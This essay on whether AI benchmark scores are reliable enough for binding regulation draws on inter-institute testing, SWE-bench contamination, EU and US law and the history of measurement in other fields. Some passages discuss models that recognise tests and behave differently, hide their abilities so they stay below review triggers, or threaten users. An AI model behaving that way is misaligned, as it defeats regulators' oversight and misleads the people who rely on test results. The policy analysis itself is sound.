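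The institutes compared their code and the model's answers and found two reasons their scores differed. They had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning, and their programs extracted its final answers differently. For example, a model that reaches the limit may never give an answer, and a program that checks for "1200" might mark "1,200" as wrong. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent. About three-fifths of the errors Singapore had first counted came from the test set-up.

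| Institute | First score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| Britain | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% |

The institutes' joint test was a successful interlaboratory comparison. It worked much like Taylor's 1931 visit to London, when he and Binks compared their X-ray equipment part by part. But the test was easy for current models, and the institutes reached agreement only after weekly meetings and shared debugging. If a law had required a score of 95 per cent, the model would have passed in Singapore and the United States but failed in Britain.

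The institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions for SQuAD2.0, a reading test. The model scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States, where testers had it reason step by step and spent more time improving the prompt. The British score shows how the model performs with basic instructions, and the American score is closer to the best it can do.

The network, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published its first best-practice guidance in 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* advises testers always to grade answers in the same way, but accepts either the same prompt for every model or different prompts, depending on the purpose of the test. That choice made a difference of more than 9 points on SQuAD2.0. A regulator would have to make it before two laboratories could meaningfully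 disagree about a score.

Two later exercises covered harder subjects. The second exercise in the series tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software tools. For its cybersecurity tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office agreed on common settings, and then each varied different ones, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. This showed which settings mattered, but the published account does not report how much scores varied between institutes. The United States, which had helped lead the first exercise, is not among the countries listed for the other two.

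The third exercise also tested whether AI systems can replace human graders. Two AI judges assessed whether agents had behaved safely and disagreed with human graders about 23 and 28 per cent of the time. The AI judges were more lenient than the human graders for most languages.

### One laboratory, twenty-three runs

A laboratory can also get different scores when it repeats the same test. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks for AI agents that use software tools. The configuration was the same each time, but the scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The agent acted differently in each run, and the AI judge wrote new grading criteria every time.

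If the scores follow a bell curve, two laboratories that each ran this test once would differ by more than 5 points about half the time, even with identical equipment. Averaging reduces the problem. With 30 runs, the standard deviation of the average would be

5.4 / √30 = 1.0 points.

Running an evaluation 30 times costs 30 times as much as running it once, and it does not correct a mistake that every run shares, as the British Association's committee discovered with its spinning coil.

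A benchmark's total score can also be steadier than its individual results. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) studied Arena-Hard, a benchmark with an AI judge. Judging the same responses to the same prompts a second time moved the total by about a point but changed the outcome for 21.2 per cent of the prompts, so most of the changes must have cancelled out. A regulator could use the total to compare two models, but would have weak evidence if the case depended on the judge's verdict on a single response.

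*SafetyRepro* found that three widely used evaluation packages implemented the same tests differently, so a rule that named the benchmark but not the software would leave room for dispute.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

Electrical laboratories had to watch for coils that changed with age. Benchmarks also change, mainly because their questions and answers end up in developers' training data.

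SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems from 12 open-source projects. An AI system has to write a fix for each one, and automatic tests check whether it works. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original set, with three engineers checking each one. Developers widely used it to show how well their models could program.

Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first being faults in the problems. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its older models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In one case, the automatic tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned,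 so a working fix that used any other name would have failed.

Those 82 problems are 16 per cent of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, had previously estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 per cent in *SWE-bench Verified*. If no model could fairly solve the 82 faulty problems, the highest legitimate score would be about 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent.

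The other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the test material in training. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce details of some problem descriptions or of the original human fixes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model referred to a detail that was in the software's later release notes but not in the problem description. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen.

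Scores could also rise without any change in the model. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the software that models use to work on the problems and raised the limits on how much text they could process. Performance improved significantly, so Epoch AI now leaves its older results out of its main graph.

The network's guidance suggests keeping test questions secret to prevent contamination. But a developer that fails a secret test cannot repeat it in its own laboratory, which would make the result harder for the developer to challenge and for the regulator to defend. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a compromise that Canada's institute has proposed. Testers would publish their purpose and methods, and withhold only sensitive material such as questions about biological weapons or details that could contaminate the test.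 An independent laboratory with access to the secret questions could then check the score.

Secrecy does not help if a model recognises that it is in a test and behaves differently from how it would in ordinary use.

### Institutes without a standard to look after

Britain and the United States both have government institutes for testing AI, with very different budgets. UK AISI, part of Britain's science and technology department, has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release and advises the government on their risks. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

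NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is smaller. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its budget at $11 million and reports a request to raise it to $28 million for fiscal year 2027. The centre would lead American testing of commercial AI systems, including for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and would also analyse Chinese models. The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $844 million to $729 million. Congress was still considering the request in June 2026.

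Britain's older measurement laboratory, the NPL, is also working on AI. Hoffmann's *Getting the Measure of AI* sets out five principles from a meeting of experts there, including measuring the real-world effects of whole systems and continuing to check a system after an organisation has adopted it. Laboratories would still need test methods to carry out these aims.

AI institutes have no equivalent, accepted by all of them, of the coils and cells that national laboratories had to compare in 1910, but they could build one. A custodian could hold secret question sets and replace any that leaked. It could also keep a fixed copy of an open model with an agreed score, so a new laboratory could check its set-up before testing anything else. The 2024 exercise on GSM8K came close to this, but the participants treated it as a trial of joint testing.

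The network has ten members, including the European Union. Its 2026 guidance covers only tests that a computer can grade, and is written for testers who use existing benchmarks. It leaves out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of whether AI helps people do something they otherwise could not, and the interpretation of results. A regulator deciding whether to block a dangerous system would probably need several of these. The network plans to work on agents next.

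### What current laws need from a test

In Europe, missing standards have already delayed part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems cover problems such as bias, inaccuracy and vulnerability to attack, and the first were due to apply on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, moved that date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including some biometric systems. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

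The regulation's reasons for the delay include both late standards and guidance and the late creation of national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers update, records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. Europe's standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. They published the first standard, which covers how a company manages quality, in October 2026.

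This is a clearer case of a law being delayed because standards were not ready than most of those from the other three fields. But companies were waiting for documentary standards, which set out in writing how to comply, so the delay does not show that laboratories had tried to measure accuracy or bias and failed to agree.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules that already apply, and a code of practice helps developers comply with them. According to the network's guidance, the code requires evaluations to be reproducible and internally valid, and to have external validity, meaning that the results hold outside the test. The LiveMCPBench runs show that reproducibility could be hard to demonstrate for agents. Developers who follow the code do not get the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard, and by October 2026 the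 Commission had not requested any such standards for these models.

One European rule depends on how an AI system behaves in practice. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the preamble, the ban covers systems designed to do this and systems without adequate safeguards for which it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". An inspector who can repeatedly make a system produce such images does not need an agreed scale. A system that did so once in 10,000 attempts would be harder to judge, because the preamble allows safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood but gives no figure.

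American state laws mostly avoid the measurement problem by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Accountants already know how to measure revenue. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised without knowing whether another laboratory would get the same scores.

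The proposals in Congress go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three bills, none of which is law, that would let the federal government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of an advanced model.

| What the rule needs | Example | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published plans and incident reports | California's SB 53 | In force |
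| Published plans and incident reports | New York's RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 |
| An independent audit | Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 |
| A harmful result that inspectors can reproduce | EU ban on AI-made intimate images without consent | In force |
| Valid and reproducible evaluations | EU code of practice | Available, with limited legal effect |
| Evidence on accuracy, bias and security | EU duties for high-risk systems | Apply from December 2027 and August 2028 |
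| A judgement that a model is too dangerous | Proposals in Congress | Not law |

### Changing what the test measures

The ICRU adopted absorbed dose after laboratories had spent two decades measuring exposure consistently. AI testers are changing what they measure much sooner. For example, in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four people who maintain software projects to review fixes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of the fixes. They came from only three of SWE-bench's 12 projects, but their judgement is closer than the automatic tests to what an employer wants to know, which is whether the code is good enough to use.

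OpenAI now recommends a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found less contamination. Doctors could keep nearly the same numbers when hospitals moved from roentgens to rads, but a score of 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified has no equivalent on SWE-bench Pro. New results therefore can't be compared directly with past ones, and a law that set its limit on the old benchmark would need a new limit.

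## Do these histories tell us when AI evaluations can support binding decisions?

A pessimist could use the histories of electricity, radiation and nanomaterials to argue that regulators will have to wait a long time before they can rely on AI evaluations. The argument runs like this:

1. A binding judgement needs a settled measurement, one on which independent laboratories agree closely enough for its use.
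2. Settling the measurements took decades in comparable fields.
3. AI evaluation is comparable to those fields.
4. Binding judgements about AI systems are therefore decades away.

If all three premises were true, the conclusion would be likely. Each of them is true of some cases and false of others.

### Do binding judgements need settled measurements?

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay comparing AI with toxic substances, recounts how American federal agencies in the 1970s drew very different estimates of risk from the same studies of asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances. The estimates differed because the agencies made different statistical assumptions and had different ways of estimating the effect of a low dose from experiments with high ones. Companies and public interest groups sued, and by the early 1980s the legitimacy of federal risk regulation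 was in serious doubt.

Some people want to avoid repeating this with AI. In 2024 seventeen researchers wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet a high standard. Governor Gavin Newsom of California gave a similar reason for vetoing the AI safety bill SB 1047. The investor Martin Casado wanted to keep the existing rules until researchers understood how much risk AI adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems.

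Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote all three in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and reply that too high a standard of evidence can prevent anyone from gathering it. Much of this evidence belongs to the companies. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. According to the chemicals essay, DuPont toxicologists realised around 1961 that low doses of the industrial chemicals called PFAS seemed to enlarge rats' livers, and the company suppressed the evidence.

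A contract can have the same effect. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that nearly bought an AI system under a licence forbidding any "test or review" of it. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations.

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce information. They list 15 process measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments and incident reports.

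This concession removes much of the disagreement. The seventeen researchers asked for strong evidence before highly committal policy, and a duty to report incidents is hardly a highly committal policy. The two sides could still disagree about how burdensome process rules are and whether they lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues call the risk of making some companies do unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which is fair for registration but less so for independent risk assessments, which require expert staff and access to the model. They argue that process rules would lead to stricter ones only if the new information persuaded policymakers. They also complain that five of the seventeen researchers had undisclosed ties to industry, which is a reason to check the researchers' argument carefully but does not refute it.

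Nanomaterials offer a partial test of the idea that process rules produce evidence. According to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Regulating nanomaterials to life, not death* (2011), industry called even the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) proposed information-gathering rules heavy-handed. The EPA later adopted a reporting rule. It also reviews new nanoscale chemicals before sale, while its scientists are still developing methods to evaluate them. Yet acceptable inhalation studies of carbon nanotubes remain scarce. A reporting rule reveals what a company already knows, so if nobody has done a study, a regulator has to require one or pay for it.

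The first premise is therefore true mainly of numerical limits, and mostly when results are close to the limit. Without a settled measure of nanotube toxicity, the EPA could order a factory to enclose its nanotubes, but it could not have defended a precise exposure limit.

### Did settling them take decades?

The totals of 36 years for X-rays and 50 for electricity include long stretches when hardly anyone was trying to make laboratories agree. Most laboratories ignored Villard's X-ray unit for more than a decade, but agreement took only six years after the London congress asked for an international committee.

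The earlier fields may have taken so long because a field has to train specialists and set up institutions before it can organise a comparison. AI evaluation already has government institutes and a network connecting them, so this gives less reason to expect a long wait.

A better argument for expecting AI evaluation to take decades is that AI, like nanomaterials, needs many measurements. A regulator might want separate tests for cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, resistance to misuse and deceptive behaviour. Settling all of these tests could plausibly take decades, but any single one would probably take less time.

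### Is an AI model like a coil of wire?

Knowing how a laboratory will measure a coil doesn't change the coil's resistance, but an AI developer who knows the test can train the model to do well on it. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, consider this the main weakness of current AI oversight. They start from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation about monetary policy that people who know how they will be assessed work towards the measure instead of the goal behind it.

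They compare this with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. They argue that AI deception doesn't need to be designed by anyone, because training rewards whatever raises the score. There is also evidence that advanced models can recognise when someone is evaluating them.

This is a problem of validity more than of agreement, since the software would have fooled every laboratory that ran the official test. Three AI institutes could likewise agree to within a tenth of a point on the score of a model that behaves well only during tests. The pessimist's argument implies that regulators could rely on AI tests once laboratories agreed, which is too optimistic in such cases.

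The remedy is to check the result in a different way. Gasser and colleagues note that the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror had no effective independent check. Its shape was wrong by about two thousandths of a millimetre, and the instrument used to verify it before launch was itself badly calibrated. For an AI model, the obvious check is its behaviour in ordinary use, but a March 2026 NIST report cited by Gasser and colleagues found that methods for monitoring systems after release were still underdeveloped.

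Gasser and colleagues also object to combining several tests into one score, because a gain in one area can hide a loss in another. Radiation protection suggests that this objection is too broad. Effective dose combines the doses to different organs using agreed weights, and governments have limited it for years. Unlike an organ, though, a developer can respond to the weights, and could raise a combined score by improving whatever was easiest to improve. Setting a separate limit for each danger would make this harder. British radiation law similarly limits the dose to the lens of the eye as well as the effective dose.

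AI benchmarks can also become outdated faster than standards bodies approve test methods. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, while an OECD guideline takes about five years, so three such benchmarks could become outdated before the OECD approved one method. Gasser and colleagues propose giving every major evaluation framework an expiry date. This would stop a regulator from relying on an outdated test, but it could leave the regulator with none if the replacement were late, as Europe's AI standards were. Alternatively, the law could name an institution and let it replace the tests. The American law of 1950 did this for electrical units by letting the Secretary of Commerce set their values.

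Finally, "dangerous capability" does not correspond to an agreed physical quantity. Weidinger and colleagues blame the open-ended design of generative AI, which encourages testers to aim at something as vague as "general intelligence". But a regulator can work without a physical quantity. Steel hardness depends on a prescribed procedure, and the 50 per cent threshold for nanomaterials is a convention. But hardness is useful because engineers have long experience of how steel of a given hardness performs. AI testers have much less evidence about how a score relates to harm outside the test, and laboratories cannot produce that evidence by agreeing on a procedure.

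### What AI testers have in their favour

AI laboratories can repeat a test much more easily than Lauriston Taylor could when he took 140 kilograms of X-ray equipment to Europe. They can send each other a model's files, which do not change in transit, or use the same model online. They can also resolve disagreements quickly, as the three institutes that tested Llama-3.1 did.

AI evaluations are cheap but not free. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a large set of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours on specialised processors for the open ones. Studies of whether AI helps people carry out an attack also need human participants, who can't be copied like software.

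AI evaluation is also better funded than early X-ray measurement was. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year. The American Bureau of Standards eventually got $30,000 a year for its X-ray programme, perhaps half a million in today's dollars.

It is harder to say how much AI will speed up the science of testing AI. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied academic scientists who use ChatGPT, and 98 per cent of those surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But they had all signed up for the product, and the paper warns that faster work on some tasks may achieve little if others remain slow.

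Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found signs of this. The scientists they surveyed saved nearly seven hours a week with AI and spent most of that time on more research. But about 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk, and many wanted help checking AI's output. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that AI was less help in the laboratory. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the ideas that AI agents will produce.

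AI evaluation mostly happens on computers, so slow laboratory work should delay it less than it delays chemistry. Its difficulty is that the work consists entirely of checking. Faster measurement alone might help very little. Instantaneous measurements would have cut only about five months from the OECD's five-year project on particle size. AI could also have shortened the drafting and analysis, but governments would still have had to agree on the text.

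### Two rival analogies

Dionne's *The regulatory landscape of nanoscience and nanotechnology* is one of eight case studies that Microsoft commissioned in 2024 and 2025 on how other fields test for risk. Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, the transcript of a podcast about the project, draws on this study to argue that a nanomaterial's risk depends heavily on its use. The same particle can reach people in different ways from a medicine, a building material or a phone, so regulators need to test it in each setting as well as on its own. Microsoft's policy director thinks the same is true of AI models.

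This fits much of what people do with AI. The same model may draft letters for a bank and advise nurses, and a regulator would learn little about either use from a single score. It also fits EU law, which regulates nanomaterials separately in food, cosmetics and industrial chemicals.

But a nanotube in a battery stays in that use, whereas someone with access to a general-purpose model can use it for banking and then try to break into a network with it. Breaking into networks belongs to no sector, so no sector regulator could have tested the model for that use first. Tests for dangers of this kind have to examine the model before release. The history of nanotechnology is also unfinished. Dionne calls the field in many ways even younger than AI, and describes the nanoscale as generally below 1,000 nm, ten times the limit in EU law.

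The eight fields differ in how strictly they use tests. According to Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, the fields that require strict tests before use, such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, have developed technical standards over decades. In cybersecurity and the stress testing of banks, regulators may use tests more to learn about risks than to trigger enforcement. Microsoft sells AI, so it has an interest in how strict AI tests are, though it supports testing both before and after release.

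The chemicals essay offers environmental health as the other analogy. In 1983, after the disputes of the 1970s, the National Academy of Sciences published a report, known as the Red Book, on how agencies should handle risk. It separated *risk assessment*, estimating how large a harm is and how certain the evidence is, from *risk management*, deciding what to do about it. Agencies were to state their assumptions openly where data were missing. Radiation protection, for example, openly assumes that even the smallest dose carries some risk of cancer.

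A regulator that states its assumptions can act before scientists agree, and critics can see which part of its decision is a judgement. For example, an AI regulator could declare in advance that it will treat any model that completes certain hacking tasks as useful to attackers until the developer shows otherwise. The essay warns that whoever controls such assumptions controls the conclusions, and notes that the 2025 presidential order on the American nuclear regulator's assumption about small doses of radiation cited no evidence for changing it.

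The essay acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The number of chemicals is fairly limited and the physics of radiation is stable, whereas developers keep releasing models and a small change can make a model much less safe. Restrictions on AI can also restrict speech, which restrictions on solvents rarely do. Even so, environmental health is the more useful guide for a regulator who has to decide now, because the histories of electricity and X-rays show how to get laboratories to agree but offer little guidance on how to decide before they do.

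### Projecting the old intervals onto AI

The table applies the historical intervals to AI, starting from either the 2019 research on unstable benchmark scores or the founding of the institutes' network in 2024.

| Historical interval | Years | Counting from 2019 | Counting from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement between laboratories** | | | |
| X-rays, from the London congress | 6 | 2025 | 2030 |
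| Electricity, from the Paris congress | 30 | 2049 | 2054 |
| X-rays, from their discovery | 36 | 2055 | 2060 |
| Electricity, from the British committee | 50 | 2069 | 2074 |
| Nanomaterials, from the first OECD discussion | More than 22 | After 2041 | After 2046 |
| **First binding rule** | | | |
| Nanomaterials | 5 | 2024 | 2029 |
| Electricity | 33 | 2052 | 2057 |
| Radiation | 60 | 2079 | 2084 |

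If AI evaluation followed the pace of these histories, laboratories would agree some time between 2025 and 2074, and the first binding rule that depends on a score would arrive between 2024 and 2084. The earliest date in each range has already passed. By 2025 the institutes had come close to agreement on one easy maths test, and no law yet depends on a particular score.

A range this wide is of little use for planning, and even the range is less secure than it looks. Suppose that AI and the three older fields were four random draws from the same population. AI would then be equally likely to come first, second, third or last in the time it took to get a binding rule. The chance that it would come first or last, and so fall outside the range of the other three, would be

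1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

The fields are not a random sample, and they are not independent of one another. The projection also treats AI evaluation as a single measurement settled on a single date, whereas a regulator will probably get a usable test for one danger years before another.

A forecast would have to estimate how many tests regulators still need, how long laboratories take to agree on each one, and how long each stays useful as models improve. If a test takes five years to settle but becomes obsolete in 18 months, laboratories will never agree on it in time. They could keep up if they agreed on a procedure for producing new tests and then settled each new one in three months. None of the three histories includes this problem, because neither the ohm nor the roentgen became obsolete so quickly.

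### Which decisions need which measurements

A regulator's need for agreement depends on what it wants to do with the result.

| Decision | What the regulator has to prove | What the measurement needs |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing a reporting duty | The developer did not file a proper report | Only a recognised need |
| Enforcing a duty to test | The developer did not carry out the tests properly | An agreed definition of what to test, and a written method |
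| Ordering a closer review | The score passed a cautious trigger | Rough agreement between laboratories |
| Refusing release in an extreme case | The result is far beyond any likely error | Rough agreement, and evidence that the test is valid |
| Enforcing a numerical release limit | The score is on the wrong side of the line | Close agreement, evidence of validity, and a custodian to maintain the test |

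Several states already have reporting duties, which can lead to firmer decisions later. Weidinger and colleagues cite an American database of side-effect reports that helped reveal cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Officials then issued a warning and changed the recommended dosage for boys aged 12 to 17. Casper and colleagues point out that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, so a reporting duty has to specify what companies must record.

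A duty to test can also begin before laboratories agree. Ho and colleagues describe a 2025 instruction from the White House budget office that requires American federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems in realistic conditions before using them. The instruction does not set a universal pass mark. Written test methods are the weak point. NIST's *Outline* of a proposed standard for AI testing puts specific methods in an appendix, partly because some are not mature. A law could let developers choose their methods at first but require them to publish enough detail for another laboratory to repeat the test.

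A trigger for review can tolerate a surprisingly noisy test. Suppose a regulator considers a model worrying if it can complete 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and that scores on this test vary from run to run as much as they did on LiveMCPBench, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The regulator sets the trigger at 10 per cent. A model whose true average is 20 would have to score

(20 − 10) / 5.4 = 1.85

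standard deviations below its average to escape review. If scores follow a bell curve, that happens about 3 times in 100. The price is that a model with a true average of 10, which the regulator does not consider worrying, would go to review half the time. This is acceptable if a review means a few weeks of further tests, and much less so if it means a year's delay. NanoDefine's procedure for classifying powders, which starts with quick methods, works in a similar way.

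The trigger does not solve the problem of validity, because a model that hides its abilities during the test will score below 10 per cent however cautious the regulator is.

### A refusal based on one score

A numerical limit is hardest to defend in court. Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that completes 20 per cent or more of the tasks in a hacking test. The regulator runs the test once, gets 23 per cent and blocks the release. The developer's laboratory runs the same test and gets 17 per cent, so the developer sues.

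The developer first argues that the score could be due to chance. With a standard deviation of 5.4 points, a model whose true average was exactly 20 would score 23 or more in nearly 30% of runs. The two laboratories' results do not conflict either, since two single runs with identical equipment would differ by at least 6 points in more than 40% of cases. The regulator would probably struggle to defend a refusal on this evidence alone.

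It could answer by running the test 30 times. If the average were still 23, chance would be a poor explanation, because the standard deviation of the average is only about 1 point. A model with a true average of 20 would average 23 or more in roughly one of every 800 such sets of 30 runs.

The developer would then dispute the set-up, arguing perhaps that the regulator let the model reason for longer or gave it better tools. In the 2024 exercise, changing the instructions moved one model's score on a reading test by more than 9 points, three times the margin in this case, and repeating the runs would not remove such a difference. The regulator needs a rule, written before the dispute, that fixes the set-up or requires testers to get the best performance they can within a stated budget. If the rule does neither, each side can defend its own choice of set-up.

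Even with a fixed set-up, the developer could argue that the tasks do not resemble real attacks. This objection is the hardest to answer with a score, so the regulator would want other evidence, such as trials by security experts or incidents involving similar models. Even if the model were dangerous, a regulator that ignored the developer's figure of 17 per cent could also lose in court for overlooking a relevant factor, as the European Commission did over titanium dioxide.

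Casper and colleagues propose letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would provide evidence that does not depend on the score. If every other company had tested its model with outside experts and this one had not, the regulator would have a reason to act even if the developer disputed the score by 3 percentage points. In February 2025, none of the seven governments they examined had given courts this power.

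Neither chance nor a 9-point difference in set-up could bring a score of 70 per cent below 20, so the developer would have to rely on the argument that the tasks are unrealistic.

The outcome at 23 per cent also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Scores of 23 and 17 favour the developer if the regulator must show that a model is dangerous, but they favour the regulator if the developer must show that it is safe, as a system of prior approval could require. A legislature can therefore make a refusal easier to defend by placing that burden on the developer, without improving the test. Some harmless models would then stay off the market until their developers could show they were safe, much as missing data led the EPA to set strict terms for nanotubes.
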